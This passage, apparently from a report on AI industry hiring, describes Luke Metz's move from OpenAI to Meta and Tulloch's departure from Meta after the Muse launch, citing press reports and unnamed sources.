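### Metz's arrival and Tulloch's exit

Luke Metz joined Meta after about seven months at OpenAI. He had resigned from the startup by Slack message in January, while Murati was telling an all-hands meeting that she had fired Zoph, according to The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting. On August 24, Fried reported, citing one unnamed source, that Metz was starting at Meta that week. An anonymous X account that follows such moves had noticed the hire first.

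Meta had thus gained a second of the six co-founders, but it appeared to have both for only about two weeks. On September 9, the day after the Muse launch, Albergotti reported that Tulloch was leaving, citing one person briefed on the matter. His decision to wait for the launch suggests that his work mattered to it, or at least that he wanted to see it through, and makes a sudden quarrel a less likely reason for his leaving.

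If InternetUA's report is right, the engineer Zuckerberg had pursued hardest moved to Anthropic, whose model led Meta's by 21 points that November. What Meta actually paid him is still unknown.
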